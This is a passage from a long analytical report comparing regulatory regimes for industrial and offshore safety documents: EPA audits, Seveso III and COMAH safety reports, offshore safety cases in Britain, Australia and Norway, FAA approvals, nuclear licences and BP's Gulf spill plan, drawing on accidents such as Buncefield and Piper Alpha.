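| 2022 proposal | Two accidents in five years, or one at a refinery or chemical plant within a mile of another | The EPA adopted a stricter rule |
| 2024 rule | One accident, or conditions that an agency thinks could cause one | Due to take effect on 10 May 2027 |
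| 2026 proposal, first option | Nothing | Not final |
| 2026 proposal, second option | Two accidents in five years | Not final; would end after ten years |

The case for outside auditors is that some firms audit themselves badly. The CSB had found that poor audits contributed to several serious accidents, and the EPA still believes that some facilities' audits are inadequate. In 2024 the agency argued that a community should not have to suffer a second accident before an objective auditor examines the plant.

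In 2026 the EPA said it still agreed with that argument but lacked the evidence to act on it. It had only a handful of accident investigations to draw on, and the successful schemes it had cited in 2022 were either voluntary or not comparable. It did not know whether there were enough qualified auditors. A bad audit could also do harm by diverting a plant's safety staff from serious problems to trivial ones. The EPA has ordered audits in settlements with individual firms and saw clear benefits, but says it can't generalise from those cases.

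Much of this data is missing because the EPA keeps withdrawing the requirement before anyone has to comply. Most of the 2017 rule never took effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule*, and the 2024 version has not yet begun to apply.

The EPA's accident figures also support the 2024 rule better than the EPA acknowledges. Of the 801 facilities that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 35% had another within ten years. From 2014 to 2023, 580 facilities had one reportable accident and 177 had more than one, together only about 7% of facilities in the Program if it had about as many then as now. A facility that has had one accident is therefore about five times as likely as the average facility to have one in the following decade. Part of the difference must come from size, since more can go wrong at a large refinery than at a cold store.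 The EPA concludes from the 65% that did not have another accident that an audit after every first accident would often be wasted, and that it can't predict which facilities will have a second. Even so, a regulator that can make only a few checks would do well to start with facilities that have already had an accident. The EPA is right that nobody has good data on whether an outside auditor would prevent the next one.

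Cost is a minor obstacle. The EPA estimates that repealing the audits would save industry about $7.5 million a year, or 3% of the 2026 proposal's total savings. If accidents continue at their recent rate, the savings over ten years would be roughly $100,000 for each facility that has an accident.

The second option, a ten-year trial, is meant to supply the missing evidence. Firms would have to send the EPA data about the audits, and the EPA would compare each plant's accidents before and after. But the trial would select plants that had just had two accidents in five years. Some would have been unlucky, and their records would improve afterwards even if the auditor did nothing. The group would also be small, since only 57 facilities had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023. To learn much, the EPA would need to compare the audited plants with similar plants that had no outside audit,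 for example by choosing at random which plants get one.

The trial would also relax the conditions meant to keep auditors independent. The 2024 rule bars people who carry out an audit from taking a job with the firm for two years afterwards. The EPA would drop this ban because it thinks the ban could deter scarce experts, and because it has no data showing that the ban prevents accidents. It would also drop the duty to send the audit results to the firm's board. The lead auditor would still have to be independent, but the team could include the firm's own employees, as it can now.

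In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (7 August 2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year. In late September, Earthjustice was still campaigning against the proposed rule. Unless the EPA changes the rule again, the audits will become compulsory in May 2027, more than ten years after the agency first adopted them.

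## What does a regulator's examination of a safety report involve?

The EPA's software checks that a plan is complete, and after that no official has to look at it. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) requires officials to examine the safety report and send the operator their conclusions. The directive is called Seveso III because it is the third version of a law named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. It covers refineries, fuel depots, chemical warehouses and other sites on land that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. It excludes offshore oil and gas, where operators need a regulator's acceptance before they start.

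### What each tier has to write

The Directive sets two thresholds for each dangerous substance. A site holding an amount between the two belongs to the lower tier. Its operator must tell the authority what it stores, how much, and what lies nearby, and must write a major-accident prevention policy. The policy sets out the operator's aims, management's responsibilities and a commitment to keep improving the control of major hazards. The operator must put the policy into practice and review it at least every five years, but has to send it to the authority only where national law requires it. The lower tier therefore works much like the record-keeping model, except that the authority knows the site exists.

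A site above the higher threshold must also produce a safety report, which has to demonstrate four things:

- The prevention policy and a safety management system are in effect.
- The operator has identified the major hazards and the ways an accident could happen, and has taken the measures needed to prevent accidents and limit the damage.
- The design, construction, operation and maintenance of the equipment are safe and reliable enough.
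- The site has an internal emergency plan.

The report must also give officials enough information to plan for an emergency outside the site and to decide which developments to allow nearby. It must name the organisations that helped write it, so readers can tell when consultants did much of the work.

A safety report has to explain why a relief valve is adequate for the accident it is supposed to prevent, whereas an American plan can just list the valve among the plant's controls.

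The operator of a new site must send the report "a reasonable period of time" before construction or operation begins. The operator must review it at least every five years, after any major accident, and whenever new facts or technical knowledge justify a review. The authority can also ask for a review. Members of the public can request the report, though the operator may be able to withhold confidential parts and release an amended version.

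The authority must inspect a site whether or not it has received a safety report, and must check that any report it has matches conditions there. It must visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless it has drawn up its own programme from a systematic appraisal of the hazards. That exception is wide, but an authority that uses it must still have a plan covering every site. OSHA had no such duty in the years before the Texas City explosion.

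### When a new site may start

Britain implemented the Directive through *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) and kept them after leaving the EU. They replaced a 1999 version based on the previous Directive. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, and the environmental regulators enforce them jointly as the competent authority.

Under regulation 9(7), the operator of a new upper-tier site must receive the authority's conclusions on a first safety report before it starts building, and on a second before it starts operating. The first report is required before construction because the designer can still choose a less dangerous process or store less of a chemical, which is much harder once the plant exists.

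Regulation 22 of the 2015 regulations gives the authority "a reasonable period" either to send the operator its conclusions or, if necessary, to prohibit operation of all or part of the site under regulation 23. The Directive requires a prohibition where the measures for preventing or limiting major accidents are "seriously deficient", and gives the operator a right of appeal.

Neither regulation says that the conclusions must be favourable.

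| State of the examination | New site | Existing site |
|---|---|---|
| The authority has not replied | Must wait | Keeps operating |
| The report makes its case | May start; inspections follow | Keeps operating; inspections follow |
| The report does not make its case, but the authority finds no serious deficiency in the measures | May start once it has the conclusions; the authority can order improvements | Keeps operating; the authority can order improvements |
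| The authority finds the measures seriously deficient | The authority prohibits operation | The authority prohibits operation |

Under an acceptance regime, a plant stays shut if its safety document is unconvincing. In Britain, the authority must decide to shut a plant and needs evidence about the plant itself to do so. The Directive puts the burden of proof on the operator, who must be able to prove at any time that it has taken all necessary measures. But an operator that fails to prove this can often keep operating while it improves its case.

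In practice the authority has more power over new sites than the table shows, because it can keep asking questions before it reaches a conclusion, and the site stays closed until the operator answers them. It has less power when the operator of an established refinery wants to add a unit, because the operator must revise the safety report and send the changes in advance, but the regulations don't require it to wait for a reply.

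HSE staff denied that they were approving anything. Shortly before the new system began in 1999, HSE official Trevor Britton wrote in *The Regulators Approach to Assessing COMAH Safety Reports* that an existing site's continued operation "does not depend on the acceptance of the safety report". The authority's first guiding principle was that its conclusions neither reduce the operator's duty nor imply that the site is safe. This principle protects the authority from blame, but it also fits what the assessors do, since they read selected parts of the report and usually don't visit the site to check what they read.

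### From the first reading to the inspection plan

The assessors follow a published handbook, the Safety Report Assessment Manual. Britton describes the original procedure. HSE has since revised the manual, but says that assessors still look for the same things in a report.

The authority first appoints an assessment manager, normally the inspector who already deals with the site. It then checks that the report contains the essential information, so that specialists don't spend time on one that is bound to fail. Next, the manager assembles a team that includes the local inspector, engineers with the relevant expertise, risk assessors who check the accident scenarios, and someone from the environmental regulator. Inspectors from HSE and the environment agencies use the same criteria and send the operator a single set of conclusions.

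The manager next decides which parts of the report the team will examine in full. The team always examines the site description, the accident scenarios and the prevention policy. The manager chooses the other parts based on the hazards and on weaknesses that assessors have previously found at this site or similar ones. Britton thought it neither possible nor sensible to examine every part of each report in detail. However, in a 1998 trial with four volunteer companies, the assessors found they needed to read the whole report to judge the parts they had selected.

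The criteria for examining a safety report fall into five groups. One covers the description of the site and its surroundings, another covers the emergency arrangements, and the other three cover most of the argument about safety.

The management criteria cover how the firm organises the work, including training, control of changes, and checks on its own performance. The safety report has to show that these arrangements control the particular hazards on the site, so a general account of the company's safety department is not enough.

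The predictive criteria concern what could go wrong, how likely it is and how many people it could hurt. *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports* (Britton, 2003) explained that operators have to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, the test that the CSB's staff later wanted for Californian refineries. The operator should ask what more it could do and why it isn't doing it. If it follows a recognised standard that fits the case, it does not have to weigh cost against risk itself, because those who wrote the standard will already have done so.

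HSE also regards a risk as intolerable if a single accident could kill 50 or more people and its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. Britain had just over 350 upper-tier sites in 2003. If every one had been exactly at this limit, the country could have expected such an accident about once every 14 years. No site operates long enough to test its estimated frequency against experience, so the assessors have to judge the reasoning behind the estimate, including which failures the operator considered and where it got its failure rates. Many operators were reluctant to estimate casualties because the figures would go on a public register.

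Engineers use the technical criteria to judge whether the equipment can do what the report says. HSE's *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Safety Report Assessment*, a chapter of the 2015 manual, tells them to look for suitable design standards, safe operating limits, maintenance, and controls on modifications. A refinery may need to provide evidence of a full risk-based inspection regime, which would be excessive for a simple warehouse. In the chapter's examples, an operator with no procedure for assessing changes to critical equipment may have a serious deficiency in its measures, and a report that doesn't explain how the operator looked for causes of leaks, such as corrosion, may have a significant omission.

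A British assessor marks a criterion "met" when the safety report contains the relevant descriptions and supporting information. Chevron's 2009 hazard analysis at Richmond left out corrosion, which would have given an assessor a reason to ask questions. The problem at Williams would have been harder to catch, because the company had a change procedure but used it badly. Assessors can also mark a criterion "previously met" if an earlier assessor was satisfied. This saves work but could let an old mistake survive, much as Williams's tracking system did.

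Assessors who can't reach a conclusion ask the operator for more information. If they suspect a serious deficiency, they visit the site before the assessment ends, because they can't serve a prohibition notice without first-hand evidence and a manager's agreement. Otherwise the team meets to agree draft conclusions, which the operator can discuss before receiving the final version. Britton expected the authority to serve an improvement notice, a legal order to correct a fault, wherever a report failed to demonstrate what it should.

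The standard of proof is moderate, because HSE took "demonstrate" to mean making the case for the site's safety, not proving it beyond doubt.

Smaller weaknesses go into an inspection plan for the following years, along with claims that inspectors need to verify on site. According to HSE's *Understanding COMAH*, a 2015 guide for operators, the first inspection takes place within six to nine months of the assessment of a revised report. The authority sends operators a draft of each year's plan in advance, with the topics and timing, and says the plan should contain no surprises.

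### How Ireland applies the same Directive

The examination is much closer to acceptance in Ireland than in Britain. The Health and Safety Authority, Ireland's equivalent of HSE, tells inspectors in its *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) to accept a report that meets the criteria and to reject one that is seriously deficient.

The inspector has four months to reach an initial conclusion. If the report is incomplete, the operator normally has one month to supply what is missing, and gets only one chance. The inspector then accepts or rejects the report within two months. After a rejection, the operator has to submit a new report and the process starts again. Under the original procedure, British assessors could keep asking for information until they had enough.

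The guidance marks each criterion with one to three asterisks. Missing a one-asterisk criterion counts as an omission, while missing a three-asterisk criterion could be enough for the whole report to fail. The three-asterisk criteria include identifying all potential major accidents and showing that the risks are sufficiently low.

For new sites, the Irish authority goes further than the text of the Directive. An operator can't begin construction or operation, or raise its stocks to upper-tier levels, until the authority is satisfied with the report and has issued "a positive conclusion and permission", which counts as acceptance in the terms used here. For existing sites, the guidance is closer to the British approach because it distinguishes between a serious deficiency in the report and one in the plant's measures, which can be established only through an inspection.

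An advantage of the Irish system is that operators know a poor argument will stop their project. But the permission also gives the operator an official endorsement to show its neighbours. To limit this, the guidance provides for inspectors to test the report's claims on later visits.

The Directive also lets each country decide whether lower-tier operators must submit their prevention policies and what counts as a reasonable time for a reply. Britton reported in 2003 that most British operators could describe their management systems without much trouble because HSE had long promoted a similar model, but that the requirement was a major change for operators and regulators in many other EU countries.

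### The first British reports

Many of the first safety reports under the 1999 regulations were poor. Phil Scott, a principal inspector at HSE who reviewed the early results, noted in *Moving Forward from Assessment to Inspection* (2001) that people were saying the authority had sent back 40% of the first round for more work. He thought the figure somewhat misleading, because a few operators had submitted many volumes that all had the same faults. Britton, writing after all the first reports had arrived, put the share at up to 30%.

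In summer 2000 the authority wrote to all upper-tier operators about the problems it was finding in safety reports. Many reports described a safety management system without connecting it to the site's major hazards. Others included a risk assessment but didn't use its results to decide which further precautions to take. Operators had often neglected human error, even where a safeguard depended on someone acting correctly.

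The letter does not seem to have helped much. In the first three months of 2001, one regional unit returned 13 (25%) of the 52 reports it received. Scott accepted that the authority had not always made clear what it wanted, and the authority was working with the chemical industry on better guidance.

These figures show that examination can find faults that a check for completeness would miss. Software can confirm that a report contains a risk assessment, but it would struggle to detect that nobody had used it. The figures are much weaker evidence of how safe the sites were. When assessors worried from a report that important safeguards were missing, they inspected the site early, and Scott says they invariably found conditions substantially better than the report had suggested.

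Writing the report can also improve the plant before any official reads it, which Britton considered the main benefit of the system. For example, a steelworks that handled carbide, a material that gives off flammable gas when wet, found two problems while preparing its report. The ground around its storage silo sloped so that water could collect there, and railway wagons carried in snow and ice, which melted into puddles in the unloading hall. The company planned to rebuild the slope and looked for ways to clear the wagons before they came in. These useful discoveries needed no sophisticated analysis, but HSE chose the example to encourage other operators, and it doesn't show how often reports lead to such improvements.

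### Two systems that looked good on paper

Scott also asked whether assessors could have prevented two accidents at upper-tier sites. Both happened before the companies submitted their reports, so he had to imagine what the reports would have contained.

In the first case, a leak of toxic and flammable gas caught fire and burned two contract welders. They were trying to seal a joint while workers switched from one gas blower to another. The job depended on controlling the gas pressure precisely, which the instruments could not do reliably. It also depended on a valve that wouldn't close because nobody had maintained it. The permit for the job recorded that the valve was letting gas through. The company had a detailed, computerised maintenance system, and could have described it truthfully in its report, with examples of it working. An assessor might have asked about the unusual pressure procedure,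 but would have had little chance of discovering the faulty valve.

The second accident released 20 tonnes of concentrated hydrochloric acid. Acid had been seeping from a joint at the base of a storage tank and eaten through the bolts. The company had inspected the tank more often than its own schedule required, but its inspection procedure left out joints and fittings. Painters had recently painted over substantial corrosion on the tanks. Scott thought even a very suspicious assessor would have been unlikely to guess this from a report, while an inspector on site would probably have seen the corrosion.

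Scott judged that inspection would have worked better than document review in both cases, but he conceded that two cases can't settle the matter. He was also arguing for more inspection, and he knew how the accidents had happened. Site visits also rely on sampling, and an inspector who had looked at a different tank might have left satisfied. Still, the two cases are useful because good documents would have made dangerous plants look sound, whereas the weak documents in the rejected reports had often made acceptable plants look bad.

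### Buncefield

Britain's most costly industrial accident, according to the Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025), happened six years after COMAH began, at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London. The depot contained three sites, all in the upper tier. Hertfordshire Oil Storage Limited, a joint venture of the oil companies Total and Chevron, owned the site where the accident began, and Total ran it from day to day.

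On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began to deliver petrol to Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. According to *Buncefield*, the COMAH Competent Authority's account of the accident's causes, the tank had two protections against overfilling. A gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room and set off alarms as the level rose. A separate switch higher up was supposed to sound another alarm and close the valves automatically.

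At 3.05 the next morning, the gauge stuck. Its display had stopped below the alarm levels, so the alarms, which control room staff usually relied on, did not sound. The switch did not work either. Petrol began to pour from the roof at about 5.37, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Shortly after 6.00, somebody who had noticed the cloud pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump. The pump probably made the spark that ignited the vapour.

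The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one, largely because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days, and the total cost exceeded £1 billion.

Investigators found that the switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not explained this to the contractor that installed and maintained the switch. The contractor's staff left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering. The gauge had stuck intermittently since August, and neither the managers nor the contractor dealt with the cause. The walls around the tanks, which should have contained any spill, leaked at joints and where pipes passed through them. The site was also handling more fuel than before, and staff had little control over two of the three pipelines that supplied it.

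An assessor can read that a tank has a gauge and an independent switch, compare this with good practice and reasonably conclude that the tank has two layers of protection. Even an inspector standing beside the tank might have missed the padlock's significance, because the specialists who maintained the switch had missed it. The other faults were easier to find. Operators could have told an inspector about the unreliable gauge, and an engineer could have examined the walls. Outside auditors had reviewed the site's management systems, but the systems were deficient and staff did not follow them properly.

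The predictive part of a safety report would have underestimated the explosion, which was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have expected from what was known at the time. An assessor can challenge an operator for ignoring a recognised danger, but is much less likely to correct an estimate when the regulator's own experts make the same mistake.

The courts fined Total £3 million and Hertfordshire Oil Storage £1 million, the latter for breaching COMAH, according to the safety magazine SHP. The judge blamed slackness, inefficiency and complacency more than cost-cutting.

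The government's safety commission had also set up the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, with an independent chairman, Lord Newton. One of the Board's four tasks was to examine how HSE and the Environment Agency had regulated the site. CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report* records that, by the time it finished in 2008, the Board had made 78 recommendations and reviewed the policies and procedures for regulating the depot. Regulators, companies and unions agreed on higher standards for every British site that stored large volumes of petrol, and the authority began checking each site's progress towards them.

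The authority later said it had changed its approach to regulation in light of Buncefield and its first ten years with COMAH. Its 2015 guide lists ageing equipment and the walls around tanks among its national inspection topics, and the authority scores each operator on the topics it inspects. According to the guide, the authority also tries to keep office-based assessment to a minimum so that inspectors can spend more time on site, checking whether the safety report is accurate.

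## What changes when operation depends on acceptance or approval?

Unlike a refinery on land, an oil platform in British waters can't operate unless the regulator has accepted its safety case. This stricter rule followed a 1988 disaster on a platform that inspectors had visited regularly.

### Piper Alpha and Lord Cullen's remedy

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform that Occidental Petroleum ran in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers took a relief valve off a pump and fitted a metal plate over the opening. The valve was still off that evening, but the night shift did not know this and started the pump when a second one failed. Gas leaked past the plate and exploded. The fire then burst the pipelines carrying gas between Piper Alpha and neighbouring platforms, which made the fire far worse. The disaster killed 167 people.

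A written permit for the maintenance job should have warned the night shift, but workers on the platform often did not follow the permit procedure. The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to investigate. His inquiry took 13 months and led to 106 recommendations (Vielvoye, 1990, *Oil & Gas Journal*).

The Department of Energy had inspected the Piper Alpha platform, found deficiencies and successfully prosecuted Occidental for some of them. But Cullen thought the department had put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety, according to the government's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The remedy was to require each operator to prepare a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator would keep under review.

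After Piper Alpha, Cullen advised against immediately requiring every gas pipeline to have seabed valves, which can shut off the gas before it feeds a fire. A minister explained in Hansard's *Offshore installations* that each operator would instead have to demonstrate in its safety case that it had made adequate provision against the hazards from its pipelines. Cullen also thought it neither necessary nor practicable to give the whole industry one standard permit system. This approach was a large change for companies that had worked under "rigid regulations applied to all installations equally", as the *Oil & Gas Journal* put it in 1991.

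Cullen saw the safety case mainly as a way for a company to assure itself that its operations were safe. Convincing the regulator was secondary, though workers and the public could reasonably expect it. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to HSE on another of his recommendations. The department had also overseen oil production, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice.

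### What a British acceptance means

The current rules are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. For oil and gas, the authority that accepts safety cases is HSE and a government minister acting jointly. The owner of a mobile drilling rig, for example, must send the authority its safety case at least three months before moving the rig into position to work in British waters. In the case, the owner must state, after considering any reservations from an independent verifier, that its list of safety-critical equipment and its maintenance scheme are suitable. The owner may not move the rig there to work until the authority has accepted the case.

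*The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's instructions to its inspectors under the previous version of the rules, sets out what HSE looks for in a safety case. The case must contain all the facts the law requires. If there is obvious evidence that the firm is breaking safety law in ways that could cause a major accident, the case can pass only if it includes a plan to correct each failing. The inspector must also judge whether the demonstrations in the case are deficient. They are deficient if the management system or audit arrangements are unlikely to work, the firm has studied its hazards too poorly to make sound decisions, or it could reasonably do more to reduce the risk.

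The last of these tests is demanding because the inspector has to think of precautions that the firm has left out. But, as with safety reports on land, the firm has to make its case, not prove it, and a favourable decision does not mean the installation is safe. Under the instructions, inspectors should rely more on professional judgement than on extensive scrutiny, and acceptance involves no verification. An inspector who accepts a case has found it well reasoned, but may not have checked that the equipment it describes exists or works.

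Acceptance changes the firm's legal position. Under the 2015 regulations, the firm must follow the procedures in its accepted safety case that could affect people's safety or the environment, and breaking them is an offence. It has a defence if following the procedure would have been bad for safety and there was no time to revise the case. British acceptance is therefore more like approval than the word suggests, because the firm is bound by what it wrote. This gives the firm a reason to promise little, for example by setting operating limits so wide that it will never exceed them. HSE instructs inspectors not to excuse firms from their own promises in normal circumstances, and to enforce the duty over significant matters, not small oversights.

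The authority can also intervene later. It can direct a firm to revise its safety case. If it doesn't accept the revision, it can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop. It can also stop an installation directly if it considers the measures proposed in the safety case insufficient.

### When a change needs a new acceptance

The firm can make minor revisions to an accepted case by itself, but a material change takes effect only once the authority has accepted it. The regulations list a few changes that always count as material, such as moving a production platform to a new location. Under the official guidance, any other change is likely to be material if it alters the basis on which the authority accepted the case. This can include changes in management as well as equipment.

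The firm is the first to judge whether a change is material, and this isn't always easy. Offshore Energies UK, the industry's trade body, has published *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, which rates examples on a scale of "Yes, Likely, Possible, Unlikely, No" and lists the factors that could alter the answer. HSE encourages firms to consult it when they are unsure.

Under the British offshore rules, the new valves at Geismar would probably have counted as a material change. But the reviewers at Williams missed the danger, so they would probably have classed the change as minor, and the regulator would never have seen it. Acceptance therefore lets the regulator veto changes that a firm recognises as dangerous, but gives it much less control over changes the firm has misunderstood.

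Individual wells go through a lighter procedure than rigs, although a well can blow out and destroy a rig. The company in charge of the well must notify the authority at least 21 days before drilling, and may go ahead unless the authority objects. The rig still needs an accepted safety case.

### How often Australia's regulator refuses

Australia's offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), publishes how many safety cases it accepts. Under the *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024*, NOPSEMA must accept a safety case if it is appropriate to the facility and the work there, and has the contents the regulations require. These include analyses of fires and explosions and of how people would escape. The operator must also satisfy NOPSEMA that it consulted the workforce effectively. For a new facility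 or a significant change, NOPSEMA can require a statement from an independent expert that the design will protect people.

Anyone planning a new production facility must notify NOPSEMA of the design before construction starts. NOPSEMA comments on the design, and the later safety case must explain how the operator dealt with each comment. This lets the regulator raise problems early, as the first safety report does for a new chemical plant in Britain.

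NOPSEMA has 90 days to respond to a new safety case and 30 days to respond to a revised one. It can respond by saying it needs longer and proposing a timetable. If it misses the deadline, any later decision is still valid, and the operator gains no right to start. Before rejecting a safety case, NOPSEMA must give the operator a reasonable opportunity to change and resubmit it.

| Decisions in 2025 | Completed | Accepted | Not accepted |
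|---|---|---|---|
| New safety cases | 14 | 12 (86%) | 2 |
| Revised safety cases | 99 | 81 (82%) | 18 |

These figures come from the quarterly tables that NOPSEMA published in February 2026, with the percentages converted into numbers of cases. A later NOPSEMA table counts 94 revisions instead of 99, so the shares are approximate. The results were similar for the first nine months of 2024, when NOPSEMA accepted 83% of new cases and 89% of revisions.

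NOPSEMA turns down about one safety case in six, so it is evidently reading them. The refusals are stronger evidence of this because operators should already have had a chance to rewrite the case. The tables don't show how many cases NOPSEMA sent back and then accepted, so they understate how often it found something wrong. They also don't give the reasons for refusal, which could range from a missing analysis to a dangerous design.

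NOPSEMA also sent its first written notification on time for every safety case in 2025, though it can meet that deadline by giving notice that it needs more time.

If NOPSEMA rejects a revised safety case, the previous one stays in force, so the platform keeps running, though the operator may be unable to make a change it wanted. The same applies to the full revision that each operator must submit every five years. NOPSEMA can then withdraw its acceptance of the old case, after at least 30 days' notice, but it rarely tries. Between 2017 and March 2026, it completed over 800 safety case assessments and gave three notices that it intended to withdraw an acceptance. Once a platform is running, the Australian system is therefore closer to the examination model than the wording of the law suggests, and an operator with a weak revision negotiates with NOPSEMA far more often than it has to shut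 down.

The number of acceptances depends heavily on what the industry is doing. According to NOPSEMA's *Australia’s Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025*, acceptances rose from 73 in 2024 to 93 in 2025 because companies were bringing in rigs to drill new wells and seal old ones.

### Why Norway avoids the word "approval"

In Norway, the owner of a mobile drilling rig needs an acknowledgement of compliance before anyone can use the rig for petroleum work. The owner applies to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which was called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024. The application describes the rig's technical condition and the owner's management system, and identifies where the rig departs from Norwegian rules. The regulator studies the application and conducts its own audits. If satisfied, it issues the acknowledgement, stating its confidence that the owner can use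 the rig within the rules.

The acknowledgement doesn't authorise any particular job, so the oil company that hires the rig needs a separate consent to drill an exploration well with it. Companies also need consent for other important steps, such as starting up a new platform, making a major modification, or using a platform beyond its planned life.

The Norwegian regulator describes these decisions as expressions of confidence and declines to approve management systems. In the early years of Norwegian oil, officials inspected installations against detailed rules, and companies became passive, waiting for inspectors to find faults and explain how to correct them. The state had in effect become a guarantor of the industry's safety, taking on a responsibility that belonged to the companies. The regulator fears that approving a management system would have the same result.

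This is easy to deal with in law. The Australian regulations state that neither acceptance nor compliance with an accepted safety case reduces the operator's other duties. But such a clause does little to change the behaviour that worries the Norwegians. A manager who has spent months getting a document past the regulator may well treat approval as proof that the work is finished. Approval can also affect officials, because an inspector who finds a serious flaw in an approved system may have to admit that a colleague missed it.

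It is less clear that avoiding the word "approval" helps. A Norwegian company still can't start drilling until the state consents, and its managers could rely on that consent as easily as on an approval. Any benefit of the Norwegian approach probably comes more from what else the regulator does, including its audits and its refusal to tell companies how to solve their problems. No one has a good way to separate the effect of the wording from that of the rest of the system.

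### Accepted and approved documents in American aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, distinguishes between approval and acceptance. It approves a document when a regulation specifically requires approval, and does so formally, for example with a letter or a stamp. It can accept other documents less formally: an inspector can write a letter, tell the airline in person, or simply raise no objection. FAA acceptance is therefore much weaker than acceptance of a British safety case, where a firm that hears nothing has to wait.

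The FAA must approve an airline's minimum equipment list, which sets out the equipment that may be out of order when an aircraft takes off. An inspector can compare the list, item by item, with a master list for that type of aircraft, and the airline's version may not be more lenient. After approval, a pilot can check the list to see whether the aircraft may leave with a broken instrument.

In 2015 the FAA issued Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, which governs safety management systems, for airlines. An airline had to get the FAA's approval for its plan to introduce the system, then submit the system itself for acceptance. In 2024 the FAA extended Part 5 to charter and sightseeing operators, among others. Existing charter operators have until May 2027 to set up their systems and send the FAA a declaration that they comply, an arrangement closer to the submission model.

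The FAA's practice fits the Norwegian argument fairly well. An official can approve an equipment list because there is a standard to compare it with and everyone can tell whether a pilot has followed it, but a management system has no master list, and most of it consists of how people behave when something unexpected happens.

### The strictest case: nuclear licences

In the United States, the operator of a nuclear power station needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The licence includes technical specifications, which set limits on conditions such as temperature and pressure and list the safety equipment that must be working. They also state what the operator must do if something fails, which may mean shutting down the reactor within hours. To change a specification, the operator must apply to amend the licence.

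The operator can make many other changes to the plant without prior approval, but must first check each one against eight criteria and keep a written evaluation. One criterion is whether the change would increase the frequency of an accident by more than a minimal amount. As with a material change offshore, the operator makes the first judgement, but the test is more precise. In an emergency, the operator may break a licence condition to protect the public if it can see no adequate way to do so within the rules.

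| Decision | What the regulator is stating | Can the firm start without it? | How the content changes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| British or Australian acceptance of a safety case | The document meets the legal test | No | The firm can make minor changes; significant ones go to the regulator |
| Norwegian consent | It has confidence that the company can do the work within the rules | No | A major modification needs a new consent |
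| FAA acceptance | It does not object | Sometimes, because silence can count as acceptance | The airline revises the document, and the FAA can object |
| FAA approval | It authorises this content | No | The FAA must approve the revision |
| American nuclear licence | It authorises operation within these limits | No | The regulator must amend the licence to change a limit |

The binding terms of a nuclear licence give inspectors definite requirements to enforce and let the public find out what the operator must do. They also delay improvements, since an operator who finds a better limit must keep to the old one until the regulator amends the licence. This delay may be acceptable for a reactor whose design changes little over decades, but it would be a serious drawback where the technology changes every few months.

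### The spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded, killing 11 people. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days. BP's regional oil spill response plan needed government approval under American law, and the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency in charge of offshore oil, had approved it in 2009.

BP's plan listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions, none of which live in the Gulf, among the wildlife that a spill might harm. It also listed a sea turtle expert who had died in 2005 as a contact. The national commission that investigated the disaster concluded that BP had copied material from government websites without checking whether it applied to the Gulf. In June 2010 a congressional committee compared the plans of five large oil companies and found that three others also mentioned walruses.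 The companies had used the same contractor, and the agency had approved each plan with the mistake in it.

The mention of walruses is evidence about the approval, though it did not make the spill worse. Anyone who read the wildlife pages and knew the Gulf would have noticed it.

The plan also stated that BP had enough equipment to recover about 490,000 barrels of oil a day, many times the rate at which the well leaked. Over several months, skimming boats collected roughly 150,000 barrels, which was about 3% of the oil and less than the plan's figure for a single day. Federal rules let companies calculate recovery capacity from the rated throughput of their equipment, so a plan could comply with equipment that would perform badly at sea. An official who checked every figure against the rules might still have approved BP's plan.

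This was a plan for cleaning up a spill, and the Minerals Management Service did not yet require offshore companies to have a safety management system. It is therefore weak evidence of how American officials would have handled a safety case. But it shows that approval does not guarantee scrutiny. A law can require an official's signature before a firm operates without ensuring that the official reads carefully or knows what to look for. The agency also collected the government's income from offshore oil while policing the companies that produced it, a conflict of interest similar to the one Cullen had wanted to remove in Britain.

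NOPSEMA's refusals are better evidence of scrutiny than any rule that firms must obtain its acceptance. To judge whether a regulator reads what it approves, an outsider can check how often it refuses, what it asks firms, and whether it publishes its reasons.

The aftermath only partly supports the fear that approval moves responsibility from the firm to the state. Legal responsibility stayed with BP, which pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 2012 and paid tens of billions of dollars in fines, compensation and clean-up costs despite its approved plan. The government was also blamed, and it broke up the Minerals Management Service. But before the accident, approval had given both BP and the government less reason to look at the plan again, and BP could answer questions about its readiness for a spill by pointing to the government's approval.

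## How much do these documents show about competence?

An American agency approved BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico even though it listed walruses, which don't live there. Chevron's hazard analysis at Richmond relied on safeguards that the team had never tested. Both companies could still show an outsider a finished document. To judge how much such a document shows about competence, the outsider has to ask what a less competent company would have produced.

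### What a pass is worth

A document is evidence of competence only to the extent that a competent firm is more likely than an incompetent one to produce it and get it past whoever checks it. If both kinds of firm would pass equally often, an outsider can't learn anything about a firm's competence from a pass, even if the document is long.

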